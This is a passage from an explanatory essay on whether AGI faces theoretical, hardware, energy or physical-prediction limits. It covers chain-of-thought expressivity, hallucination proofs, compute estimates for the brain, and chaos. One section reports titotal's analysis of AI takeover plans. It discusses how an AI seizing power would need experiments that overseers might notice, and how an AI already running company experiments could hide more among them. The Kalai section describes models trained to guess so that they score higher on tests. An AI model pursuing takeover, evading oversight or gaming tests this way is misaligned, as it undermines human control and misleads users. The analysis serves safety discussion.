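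### What writing adds

Merrill and Sabharwal's first theorem doesn't cover a model that reads its own output, as they say themselves. Every chatbot does this. In a second paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), they worked out how much a model gains from writing intermediate tokens before it answers:

| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
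|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, such as following the shell game |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer adds up these movements to get the machine's current position on the tape, then uses attention to find the symbol the machine last wrote there. The machine reads that symbol next, and the symbol and the current state together determine the next step. Imitating t steps therefore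 takes t tokens.

The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual way of rescaling numbers between layers, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is probably impractical. A bigger limitation is that the proof, like the approximation theorem that enthusiasts cite, guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. In an experiment by He and colleagues, Qwen3-32B played a version of the shell game described in words, which a program of a few lines could solve without mistakes. Allowed to reason at length, the model was right 62% of the time after four moves and 29% after eight. None of the models they tried exceeded 7.5% on longer sequences.

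Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved a theorem about training. For any function that a computer can compute efficiently, there is a training text from which even a linear next-token predictor will learn to approximate it. A linear predictor only adds up weighted inputs and picks the token with the highest total. On its own it can't compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1. But it can do so if it first writes down another bit, c:

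c = 1 if a + b > 1.5, and otherwise 0

XOR = 1 if a + b − 2c > 0.5, and otherwise 0

Each line is a linear rule, so the learner only has to learn two easy steps. But under standard assumptions, no efficient method can learn every efficiently computable function from inputs and final answers alone. Malach also trained a 775-million-parameter network without attention to multiply four-digit numbers step by step. It did about as well as a seven-billion-parameter transformer that other researchers had trained for arithmetic.

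This theorem refutes the strongest form of premise 2, that predicting the next token is itself a barrier to general intelligence. Malach writes that a next-token predictor could learn any intelligent agent that a computer can simulate, "given the right dataset". That dataset has to spell out the intermediate steps of the computation, and nobody has such a record of a human mind, because people write down conclusions and only a little of the reasoning. So the theorem doesn't show that ordinary text is enough, but it does suggest why training on long chains of reasoning helps so much.

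### Tasks that need too many operations

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, claim that language models cannot carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity, including tasks for agents, or check whether someone else has done them correctly. They argue that a model does a fixed amount of computation on an input of a given length, whatever the question, and that this amount grows roughly with the square of the length. Some tasks need more computation than that by any method, so a model that answers them anyway must sometimes be wrong.

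This limit holds for an answer of fixed length, but a longer chain of thought gives the model more computation. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications by the method taught in school. Nobody would pay for a model to write them all out, but an agent can write a few lines of code that a laptop runs in about a second. The laptop then limits how much the whole system can compute, and the model only has to choose the right program.

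The claim about checking has the same weakness. A program can quickly confirm that a delivery route visits every town and is shorter than 500 kilometres. Confirming that no shorter route exists can be extremely hard for any computer or person, not only for a language model.

### Whether human behaviour is too hard to learn

Premise 2 is also about learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that no feasible method can learn human-like behaviour from data. They imagine an engineer working under ideal conditions, who can use any machine learning method and draw as many examples as she has time for, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She has to produce a program of at most K bits in a feasible amount of time. The program only has to behave appropriately in new situations noticeably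 more often than chance.

The proof builds on a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara about a source of examples, each labelled 0 or 1. The source is guaranteed to fit one of two cases. Either some program of at most K bits predicts every label, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. Hirahara proved that deciding which case holds is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for thousands of famous problems for which no one has found one. If the engineer's method worked, she could apply it to the source and test the resulting program on new examples. If the program beat a coin toss, a short program that predicts every label must exist, and if it didn't, no such program exists. She would then have a fast method for an NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists think there is none, and if they are right, her method can't exist.

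Michael Guerzhoy objected later that year that the proof rests on an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. The reduction works only if the engineer's method succeeds on whatever source Hirahara's problem supplies, and the pattern in such a source can be as hard to find as one concealed by a good cipher. Van Rooij and colleagues have therefore shown that no feasible method can learn from every possible source, but not that human behaviour is one of the sources it would fail on. Guerzhoy adds that repairing the proof will require defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for what a particular learning system is predisposed to learn.

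His objection looks decisive, because without it the argument would also prove something false. The mathematics doesn't depend on the examples being human behaviour. If the situations are photographs and the behaviour is saying whether a photograph shows a cat, the same steps would show that no feasible method can learn to recognise cats better than chance, yet programs have done so for years. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their theorem describes how the difficulty grows as situations become longer, so success on small ones doesn't refute it. But a child faces the same growth and still learns to talk, from far fewer words than a language model reads.

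Evolution has very likely prepared children for human languages, which are a tiny part of all the languages a mathematician could define. This supports Guerzhoy's point that a learner with suitable predispositions, learning from a suitable source, can succeed where the general problem is intractable. Experiments are needed to determine whether the predispositions of neural networks are suited to learning human behaviour.

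### Two explanations of hallucination

People say that a model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were a fact. Xu and colleagues, in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), argue that no language model can ever be free of this. The proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinities are larger than others. List all possible models, list all possible questions, and then define the correct answer to each question so that the model with the same number gets it wrong:

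| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| "Correct" answer | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list now gives at least one wrong answer. The result applies to any architecture and any amount of training, and even to pocket calculators, because it assumes only that the models are computable and that someone can list them. It doesn't show that models fail on questions anyone would want to ask, because the correct answers in the proof are chosen only to contradict the models. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities, and those include most of the errors that users notice, such as invented references.

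*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, gives a more useful explanation, starting with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once. The share of facts that appear once in a sample is a good estimate of the share missing from it, so about 20% of the birthdays people ask about should be missing from the training text. A model that has only been pretrained will then get at least roughly 20% wrong, because it has learned to produce plausible text and a wrong date is just as plausible as the right one.

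Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that is 10% sure of a date gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests announce a confidence threshold t and take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then scores on average

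p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

if it answers, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it does better to abstain.

Kalai and colleagues also deny that hallucination is inevitable. A system that looked up answers in a correct database, used a calculator for arithmetic, and said "I don't know" to everything else would never state a falsehood. This doesn't contradict the diagonal proof, which counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues count only false statements, which are what users complain about.

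### Claims of limits at any scale

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) use many such results to argue that larger models will keep failing in five ways, starting with hallucination. They repeat the diagonal proof and then claim that every model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. As printed, the proof of this second claim fails because it assigns question k to the model numbered k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so only one question is designed to defeat each model. A simple repair is to assign the questions so that each model on the list comes up infinitely often.

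Even the repaired theorem doesn't show that a model will often be wrong in use, because people may almost never ask the infinitely many questions it gets wrong. Suppose that each query is question k with probability 1/2ᵏ. A model that is right on the first 30 questions and wrong on all the others gets infinitely many questions wrong, but it answers fewer than one query in a billion incorrectly. A 2025 reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, makes this point.

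Mohsin and colleagues make a sounder argument from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could put the right answers for those in a table, and the model and table together would be the algorithm that Turing ruled out. So any model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs. Mohsin and colleagues point out that programmers do ask whether a loop will end, but they usually ask about loops that another programmer designed to end, and a tool that can't determine the answer can return "unknown".

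Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a finite model can't store unlimited facts. This is true of the weights, which is why developers give models search engines. Mohsin and colleagues discuss search as a partial remedy with problems of its own. Several of the other limits they describe, such as poor use of long inputs, depend on how developers train current models. These limits are measured results with a theoretical explanation, and they may change with the next design.

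A more careful synthesis is Majumdar (2026), *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. It criticises the diagonal proofs for not telling anyone how much failure to expect, and proposes a ceiling for each kind of task:

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

Y is the correct output and X is the model's input. H(Y) measures how uncertain the output is before anyone sees X, and I(X; Y) measures how much of that uncertainty X removes. If someone asks a model for his sister's birthday and it has no information about her, H(Y) is about 8.5 bits, X removes none of them, and the ceiling is 0. Once the model can read her birthday in his calendar, the ceiling rises to 1. A larger model would not have raised the ceiling, because the birthday would still have been missing from the input. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, like the argument about self-training, and would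 apply equally to a human assistant.

Majumdar separates information that somebody could supply from matters of taste that have no fixed answer, as in creative writing. For formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs, the ceiling is 1, so the theory puts no limit on reliability in the fields where reinforcement learning has worked best. Majumdar finds that the top scores on most writing benchmarks have largely stopped rising well below the maximum, while the mathematics benchmarks that have levelled off did so near a perfect score. This fits the theory, though disagreement among human or automated graders could produce the same pattern. A separate result about long outputs is related to LeCun's formula, and how much it matters depends on whether a model can recover from its mistakes.

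*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) makes the boldest claim, that AGI can't emerge from current kinds of neural network at any scale. Its argument is philosophical rather than mathematical. It draws on John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word, and it describes neural networks as static function approximators that can't reorganise themselves. The Chinese Room, like Bender and Koller's claim about meaning, doesn't limit what a system can do. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against the idea that a static network can't learn anything new, at least on short tasks.

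### What the theorems rule out

No system that has to answer every question can be perfectly reliable, because some questions have no computable answer and others depend on facts the system has no access to. A system that may abstain can avoid false statements by declining to answer, so its designers have to choose between answering more questions and making fewer errors.

If the usual conjectures hold, language models also cannot solve every instance of certain hard problems both exactly and quickly. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values meets a long list of conditions. A transformer with a polynomially long chain of thought can solve exactly the problems in P. If satisfiability is not in P, as nearly all complexity theorists believe, no amount of training will produce a transformer that solves every instance in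 a polynomial number of tokens. Calling ordinary software won't help, because that software has the same limit.

People have this limit too and still get a lot done. In 2006, researchers found the shortest possible tour of 85,900 points from a chip-design problem and proved that no other was shorter, although finding shortest tours is NP-hard in general. Delivery companies rarely need the shortest route, since one that is 1% longer is good enough. Hardness is most reliably an obstacle when someone has arranged for the typical instance to be hard. Cipher designers do this by choosing problems whose randomly generated instances nobody knows how to solve. It is another conjecture that nobody ever will, but if it is correct, a well-made cipher will withstand models far more capable than today's.

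## Limits set by chips and energy

The theorems above count the steps in a computation, whatever each step costs. In practice every step takes electricity, time and space on a chip, and Dettmers thinks these costs will stop AI well short of AGI. His December 2025 post (an AI model wrote more than 95% of its text from his dictation, as he explained a month later) rests on four premises:

1. Computation is physical, and moving data to where a chip can use it costs time and energy.
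2. Steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources.
3. Chips used to improve fast enough to cover this growth, but they have used up their one-off improvements.
4. Developers can therefore keep scaling for only one or two more years.

Processors keep data in caches, small memories near the part that calculates. Larger caches use the same technology as smaller ones but are slower because the data has further to travel. Smaller transistors make calculation much more efficient but help less with moving data. Dettmers says that a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations per second, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough. He also considers the transformer close to the physical optimum for combining nearby and distant information, so he doesn't expect a new architecture to help much.

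His main example of exponentially growing resources is physics, where experiments cost billions and physicists learn less and less from them. In statistics, the relationship is more exact: the typical error of an estimate falls at best as 1/√n, where n is the number of data points, so halving the error takes four times the data. Whether this amounts to diminishing returns depends on the measure of progress. If a model's error per step followed the same rule, halving it would double the length of task the model can complete, by the formula that Sinha and colleagues used. The data needed would then grow with the square of the task length, which is steep but not exponential. A task ten times as long would take a hundred times the data.

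The premise about chips concerns graphics processing units (GPUs), which train and run most AI models. Dettmers thinks their performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from features that manufacturers can add only once. The clearest example is the use of shorter numbers. Going from 16 bits per number to 8 and then to 4 lets a chip move four times as many numbers over the same wires, but only two more halvings remain before each number is a single bit, and each halving makes the numbers less precise. Dettmers expects the gains from arranging GPUs better in racks to run out in 2026 or 2027. Asterisk gives some support for the claim about cost. It found that transistor density on the best hardware was still growing exponentially at the time of its analysis, but that density at the best available price had stagnated more than a decade earlier.

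The post's title is stronger than its argument because Dettmers defines AGI to include physical work. He thinks robots will have limited impact, since data from the physical world is too expensive to collect and factories already have specialised machines. Like Deep Dish's test for AGI, his definition could exclude a machine that did every office job, in this case because it couldn't fold laundry.

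### Unused capacity

Dan Fu, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, replied within days in a post called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He also oversees kernels at Together AI, which sells computing for AI. Kernels are the low-level programs that control how a GPU carries out each calculation, so he and his employer have an interest in the view that better software can get much more out of existing chips.

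He argues that developers waste most of the hardware they have. Asterisk gives the total computation in a training run as

C = training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilization

where utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that does useful work. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu puts utilization at about 20% in training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4. In inference, which means running a finished model, it is often below 10%. Take 100,000 GPUs with a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, training a model for 100 days. At 20% utilization they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and at 40% they would perform twice as many. Forecasters who simply add up peak speeds miss this, as *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out.

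SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* describes how software changes raised the output of an AMD chip running DeepSeek-V4-Pro 110.5-fold in 26 days. The engineers started from an untuned version that produced only 20 tokens per second per chip, so the increase mostly reflects how poor that version was. Fu also told the MAD Podcast that agents have become good enough to help write kernels, which could speed up such tuning.

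But better utilization is another one-off improvement. Even perfect software could raise it from 20% by only a factor of five. Some of the capacity is idle because data arrives from memory too slowly, as Dettmers says, and software can fix this only where it can avoid moving the data. Fu's figures show that the limit is further away than Dettmers thinks, but by a few years of growth at most.

Dettmers weakens his conclusion more by saying that small companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai have reached frontier performance without many resources. He also warns that better methods could turn the largest companies' hardware into a liability. If better methods can replace hardware to that extent, progress would not stop when hardware stops improving.

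### The forecast so far

Fu also argued that released models lag behind the hardware. In December 2025, the public had not yet seen models trained on clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs. The Next Web (2026) links the training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote "100K+" in his post about the model, apparently meaning the number of GPUs, and says 400,000 more are coming. Huang has a commercial interest in this account, because Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and wants to sell those GPUs.

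The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI gave the best model a score of 150 in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) put the best model at 167. The top score therefore rose by about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch measured over the two years to September 2026. These figures show no plateau, although Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini might signal one. The rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 all came after his post.

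Dettmers's forecast of one or two more years of scaling is harder to judge, because the period ends between December 2026 and December 2027. The index can also rise steadily while each point costs more to gain. Going from 100,000 GPUs to 400,000 is a fourfold increase, and two more such increases would require 6.4 million. At roughly 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, these would draw about 13 gigawatts, as much as a dozen large nuclear reactors produce. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the biggest site in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 0.95 gigawatts. Developers could eventually build a cluster of 6.4 million GPUs, but they could not keep quadrupling its size every year or two. Dettmers is probably right about this limit, even if his date turns out to be a few years early.

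### Slower growth and a ceiling

If scaling does slow down, AGI may arrive later, but that alone doesn't prevent it from arriving. Suppose a system that could do all cognitive work needed 100 times as much computation as the largest training run so far (an invented figure). The wait would depend on how fast the largest run grows:

| Growth in the largest training run, per year | Years until it is 100 times larger |
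|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.3 |
| 2 times | 6.6 |
| 1.3 times | 17.6 |
| 1.1 times | 48.3 |

Anyone planning for the next decade will care which row is right, but no row supports the word "never", which Dettmers uses in a heading. To justify it, he would need to show that AGI requires more computation than anyone will ever have.

The same gap affects his argument against superintelligence. He says an AI improving itself would face the same rising costs as human engineers, so it would fill gaps in its abilities instead of taking off. This is a good objection to the idea that self-improvement must run away. But it doesn't establish where the improvement would level off, and a system that improved slowly could still end up well above human ability.

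In an earlier forum comment, Dettmers proposed a ceiling, writing that "two orders of magnitude of additional capability are realistic". He called anything more wishful thinking, citing limits such as heat and the speed of light. One reader of *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near*, a 2021 post by Steven Byrnes, replied that such limits apply to a chip's performance and not to its price. Manufacturers could keep learning to make the same chip more cheaply, and customers could then buy more of them. Even if Dettmers were right about the ceiling, it would rule out AGI only if AGI needed more computation than the ceiling allows. His case that it does relies on an estimate of how much computation the brain performs.

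### How much computing a brain does

The simplest way to make such an estimate is to count signals. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, and each receives signals through perhaps 10,000 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. If each neuron fires 200 times a second and each signal counts as one operation, the brain performs

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 10,000 × 200 = 1.7 × 10¹⁷

operations per second. In *Brain vs Deep Learning Singularity* (2015), Dettmers attributes this method to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI by about 2030, and argues that it leaves out most of what neurons do. The dendrites, the branching fibres that carry signals into a neuron, can produce electrical spikes of their own. Dettmers therefore treats each neuron as a small neural network that combines its inputs over several moments in time. His calculation multiplies these quantities:

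| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Time steps per second | 200 |
| Synapses per neuron × recent time steps | 10,000 × 5 |
| Dendritic branches per neuron × recent time steps | 250 × 5 |
| Product | 1.075 × 10²¹ |

Dettmers estimated that the brain performs nearly two million times as many operations per second as the fastest computer of 2013, which managed 0.58 × 10¹⁵ in practical use. He called his estimate a lower bound because it leaves out learning, protein signalling, changes in gene activity and the brain's non-neuronal cells. He concluded that a singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence past the human level, was unlikely this century. By 2021 he was saying that AGI would be physically impossible on classical computers.

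Byrnes objects that the formula pairs every synapse on a neuron with every dendritic branch, although most synapses aren't on any given branch. A simulation could process each synapse, add up the effects on each branch, and then combine the branches. That takes about 10,000 + 250 operations instead of 10,000 × 250, or about 240 times fewer. It could also store the neuron's current state and update it at each step, which removes most of the factor of 25 for recent time steps. Most synapses are silent at any moment, which reduces the computation by roughly another factor of ten. Byrnes puts the total reduction at a factor of about 50,000.

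Byrnes asks readers not to treat 10²¹ divided by 50,000 as his estimate, since he is only showing that 10²¹ lacks support. He defers to Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, in which most methods give between 10¹² and 10¹⁸ operations per second. In December 2025, Byrnes added that he was more confident in this criticism than ever.

The estimates could span a factor of a million because each multiplies several quantities that nobody has measured well. Errors of a factor of 100 in three of them would be enough. The larger disagreement is about which biological details affect what a person thinks and which only keep the cell running, and measuring more synapses won't settle it. Byrnes thinks that building a brain-like AGI would be far easier than understanding every detail of the brain, but he calls the dispute over those details "intuitions knocking against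 each other".

### What a machine would need

Even an exact figure for the brain would give only an upper bound on the computing power that human-level intelligence requires, and Dettmers needs a lower bound. If a computer can simulate a brain with 10²¹ operations per second, that is enough for human-level intelligence, but another program might need far less. Simulating all the neurons of someone doing long multiplication would take an enormous computer, while a pocket calculator does the same multiplication with a few thousand transistors. Another reader of Byrnes's post gives the example of convolution, which Dettmers uses to model neurons and which combines two lists of numbers. For lists of a million numbers, the fast Fourier transform, a standard shortcut, needs thousands of times fewer operations than the direct method.

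Dettmers anticipated this objection, arguing that brains use so much food energy that evolution must have heavily optimised them, so it is naive to expect engineers to do the same work with much less. That is a reason to doubt that anyone will build a better brain out of cells, but a much weaker reason to doubt silicon, because evolution favoured brains that used less food, not brains that did less arithmetic. At the other extreme, Byrnes concludes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that a gaming GPU would probably be enough for an AGI that thinks at human speed. He estimates that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes. He admits to lingering doubts, and no one has built such a system, so his estimate isn't evidence that AGI is near.

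A rate of 10²¹ operations per second no longer looks like a ceiling. At a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ each, 400,000 GPUs could perform 8 × 10²⁰. Real performance would be several times lower, and Dettmers used a stricter benchmark that penalises slow communication between chips. But his claim covered the whole century, and after eleven years the gap is perhaps a factor of ten.

His best remaining argument is about energy. Commenting on a forum as tim_dettmers, he argues that the brain runs on about 20 watts and packs its computation far more densely than silicon ever will, because chips that dense would overheat and nobody could manufacture them reliably. He may be right, but a data centre can be much larger than a brain and use far more power. If silicon needed a million times as much energy as a brain for the same work, one human-level system would draw 20 megawatts, and Colossus 2 has enough power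 for 47 of them. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, each would use $1,600 of electricity an hour, too much for almost any job. If silicon needed only ten thousand times as much energy as a brain, the electricity would cost $16 an hour.

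## Limits on predicting the physical world by calculation

Some calculations would remain out of reach even if electricity were cheaper. The laws of physics that matter in daily life are in textbooks, so any AI that can read the internet has access to them. But titotal, the computational physicist who is the source for this part of premise 4, points out that knowing a law is very different from working out its consequences. For most materials, the exact calculation would take more computing power than anyone will ever have. A more intelligent system would need the same number of steps unless it found a different method.

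### Twenty-eight electrons

In the main example, which comes from semiconductors, titotal asks how long it would take to calculate the band gap of any given material to within 1%. The band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a solid cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs.

In principle, this means solving a single equation, Schrödinger's. The difficulty is that electrons repel one another, so physicists can't work out where each one goes separately. The solution, called the wavefunction, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons at once. Take one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the repeating unit of table salt, which have 28 electrons between them. On a coarse grid with ten points along each of the three dimensions, each electron has 10³ possible positions, so the number of arrangements is

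(10³)²⁸ = 10⁸⁴

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Because electrons are interchangeable, the list can be shortened by a factor of 28! (about 3 × 10²⁹), but it would still be too long for any computer to store.

Physicists therefore solve easier equations. Density functional theory (DFT) replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point in space, and has to approximate how the electrons affect one another. Its simplest version, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as part of a gas of uniform density. A method called GW needs more computation, but accounts for how the other electrons weaken the repulsion between any two.

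With N electrons, titotal takes the running time to grow as N³ for LDA and N⁴ for GW. Suppose LDA needs one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core supercomputer, and ignore any other difference in cost between the two methods:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 16 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

LDA often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. A quick version of GW does much better but is still off by 20% or more for some materials. The full version is sometimes almost exact, but in the 2006 comparison that titotal uses, it was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. So no available method guarantees accuracy within 1%, however long it runs.

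### Faster methods and more accurate ones

The figure of 19,000 years was out of date when titotal published it in 2023. GW is slow mainly because it sums over pairs of orbitals, the states that single electrons can occupy, and the number of pairs grows quickly. *Breaking the theoretical scaling limit for predicting quasi-particle energies* (2014) replaced these sums with averages over random mixtures of orbitals. This works for the same reason that a pollster needs about as many respondents in a large country as in a small one. The computation required then grew almost in proportion to the number of electrons, which physicists had implicitly assumed was impossible.

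In *Swift GW beyond 10,000 electrons using fractured stochastic orbitals*, Vlček, Li and colleagues (2018) reduced the computing time for more than 10,000 electrons to under 2,000 core-hours. That would take about 16 hours on titotal's 128 cores, or about one ten-millionth of the estimate. In *StochasticGW-GPU*, Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) handled clusters of silicon and hydrogen with up to 35,144 electrons in minutes, using about 1,000 GPUs.

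A better algorithm overturned titotal's estimate of the time these calculations take, but it did not make them more accurate, so titotal's point about accuracy still stands. Both groups use one-shot GW, which solves the equations in a single pass and is the kind of quick method that titotal says can miss by 20%. Vlček and colleagues say that a follow-up correction, which takes little computation, brings the results closer to experiment. Random sampling adds further error. Thomas and colleagues keep it below 0.03 electronvolts, but that is nearly 3% of the band gap of ordinary silicon, so sampling error alone could put the result outside the 1% target unless they took more samples.

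Machine learning has made some progress on accuracy. In 2023, titotal wrote that machine learning mostly sped up DFT without improving it, because the models learned from DFT's own results, but didn't rule out something better. Microsoft's Skala, released in 2025, is a neural network that supplies the part of DFT that physicists have to approximate. It learned from calculations on small molecules that were much more accurate than DFT and took much more computation. For the energy needed to break such molecules into atoms, Skala's average error is about one kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard of accuracy in chemistry, and it takes roughly as much computation as ordinary DFT. Skala doesn't solve the separate problem of predicting band gaps of arbitrary solids.

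The best-known success is with proteins, chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. Simulating the folding atom by atom usually takes far too much computation. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 instead learned from shapes that biologists had already measured. In a blind test in 2020, its median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of an experiment. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 extended the method to proteins bound to other molecules, such as DNA.

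AlphaFold shows that prediction can succeed even when exact calculation is hopeless, but it didn't solve the general problem. Evolution favours proteins that fold reliably, so those found in living things are probably easier to predict than an arbitrary chain. AlphaFold also compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives, so it may do worse on proteins unlike any in nature. Its success doesn't show that similar methods will work as well for band gaps, since theorists have been refining approximations to a known equation for decades and there may be less left to find.

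A rough prediction is often enough. Physicists looking for a new material may start with 10,000 candidates and use simulations that need little computation to discard the worst 90%, then repeat this twice with more careful ones. That leaves ten to make in the laboratory. The simulations can be quite inaccurate as long as they don't discard the best candidates.

### What calculation leaves to experiment

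Some predictions fail because information is missing. Someone who could solve Schrödinger's equation exactly still couldn't predict the band gap of a particular lump of silicon without knowing its temperature and impurities. In another of titotal's examples, an AI has to guess a person's password after chatting with them for a week, and learns that it is the name of their first cat. If nothing in the chat is related to the name, more thought won't help, just as a larger model can't work out a birthday that isn't in its input.

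titotal applies these limits to plans for seizing power. An AI that could calculate every step in advance might act within days and succeed at the first attempt. If even one step is beyond calculation, the AI has to experiment, which takes time. It will also make mistakes, because it is working from approximations, and it may not be able to undo some of them. People might also notice any of its experiments. Many takeover scenarios depend on secrecy, so titotal suggests that watching for experiments by AI systems could be a valuable safety measure.

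After examining the steps of one well-known scenario, titotal estimated a greater than 99% chance that at least one was beyond practical calculation, but stressed that the judgements about individual steps were guesses. Critics replied that an AI would choose a different plan that avoided the hard calculation. But titotal does not accept this reply unless someone produces a plan that works. Each side asks the other for proof, and neither has provided it. How much running experiments would compromise an AI's secrecy also depends on the setting. An AI that a company already uses to run experiments could run more of them without attracting much attention.

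### Twelve bounces

Chaos limits prediction in a different way. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, define chaotic systems as those in which uncertainty grows exponentially with time. Weather is the classic example, and they say that after about ten days, simulations predict it less accurately than historical averages do. Forecasts that combine many slightly different simulations into probabilities stay useful somewhat longer. In 2024, Google DeepMind's GenCast outperformed the leading European forecast of this kind up to 15 days ahead.

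AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, works out the growth for a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks stand in a triangle, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the next. A ball bounces between them without friction. Suppose its path is off by a small distance d when it reaches a disk. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits a surface tilted by an extra angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles this, so the ball leaves in a direction that is wrong by at least 2d/R. By the time it has travelled a distance L to the next disk, the error is at least

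(2L/R) × d = 5d

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. An initial error the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows after 12 bounces to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one. Measuring the ball's position more precisely doesn't help, because by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, this makes its speed and direction less certain.

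By the same formula, better measurement buys very little:

| Initial error | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1.9 |
| 0.01 mm | 4.7 |
| 0.0001 mm | 7.6 |
| Size of an atom | 11.9 |

Predicting ten more bounces, from the first row to the last, takes a ten-million-fold improvement. No intelligence can do better than the last row by prediction alone.

Some statistical patterns in a chaotic system can usually be predicted even when its exact behavior can't. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such patterns. They add that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably, so even statistical forecasts fail.

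### Processes without shortcuts

The pinball player lacks information, but the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram described an obstacle that remains even with perfect information. He calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to find its outcome than to work through all the steps. The orbit of a single planet around a star is reducible, because an astronomer can calculate where the planet will be in a thousand years without calculating its positions in between.

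Wolfram's standard example of an apparently irreducible process is a pattern called Rule 30. It starts with a single black cell in a row of white ones. The color of each cell in the next row depends on the three nearest cells above it. The new cell is black if the left one is black and the other two are white, or if the left one is white and at least one of the others is black. The column below the original black cell looks random, and there is no known way to find its millionth cell without essentially computing the rows before it, although nobody has proved that a shortcut is impossible.

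Irreducibility prevents a predictor from skipping steps, but a fast computer can still run through them sooner than the real process does. Irreducibility also applies to exact outcomes, and rough ones may be easy to predict. For example, about half the cells in the centre column of Rule 30 are black in the long stretches that people have checked. Irreducibility can also make AI harder to control. If a trained network's behaviour is irreducible, its developers can't find out exactly what it will do without running it, which makes it harder to establish in advance that the network is safe.

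### Prediction and control

Professional pinball players can play for a very long time without ever predicting twelve bounces. They catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. AI Impacts describes this technique on the same page where it concludes from the pinball calculation that skill has a ceiling, because a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan to do consistently well. The conclusion doesn't follow, because players can plan to avoid the chaotic motion without being able to predict it.

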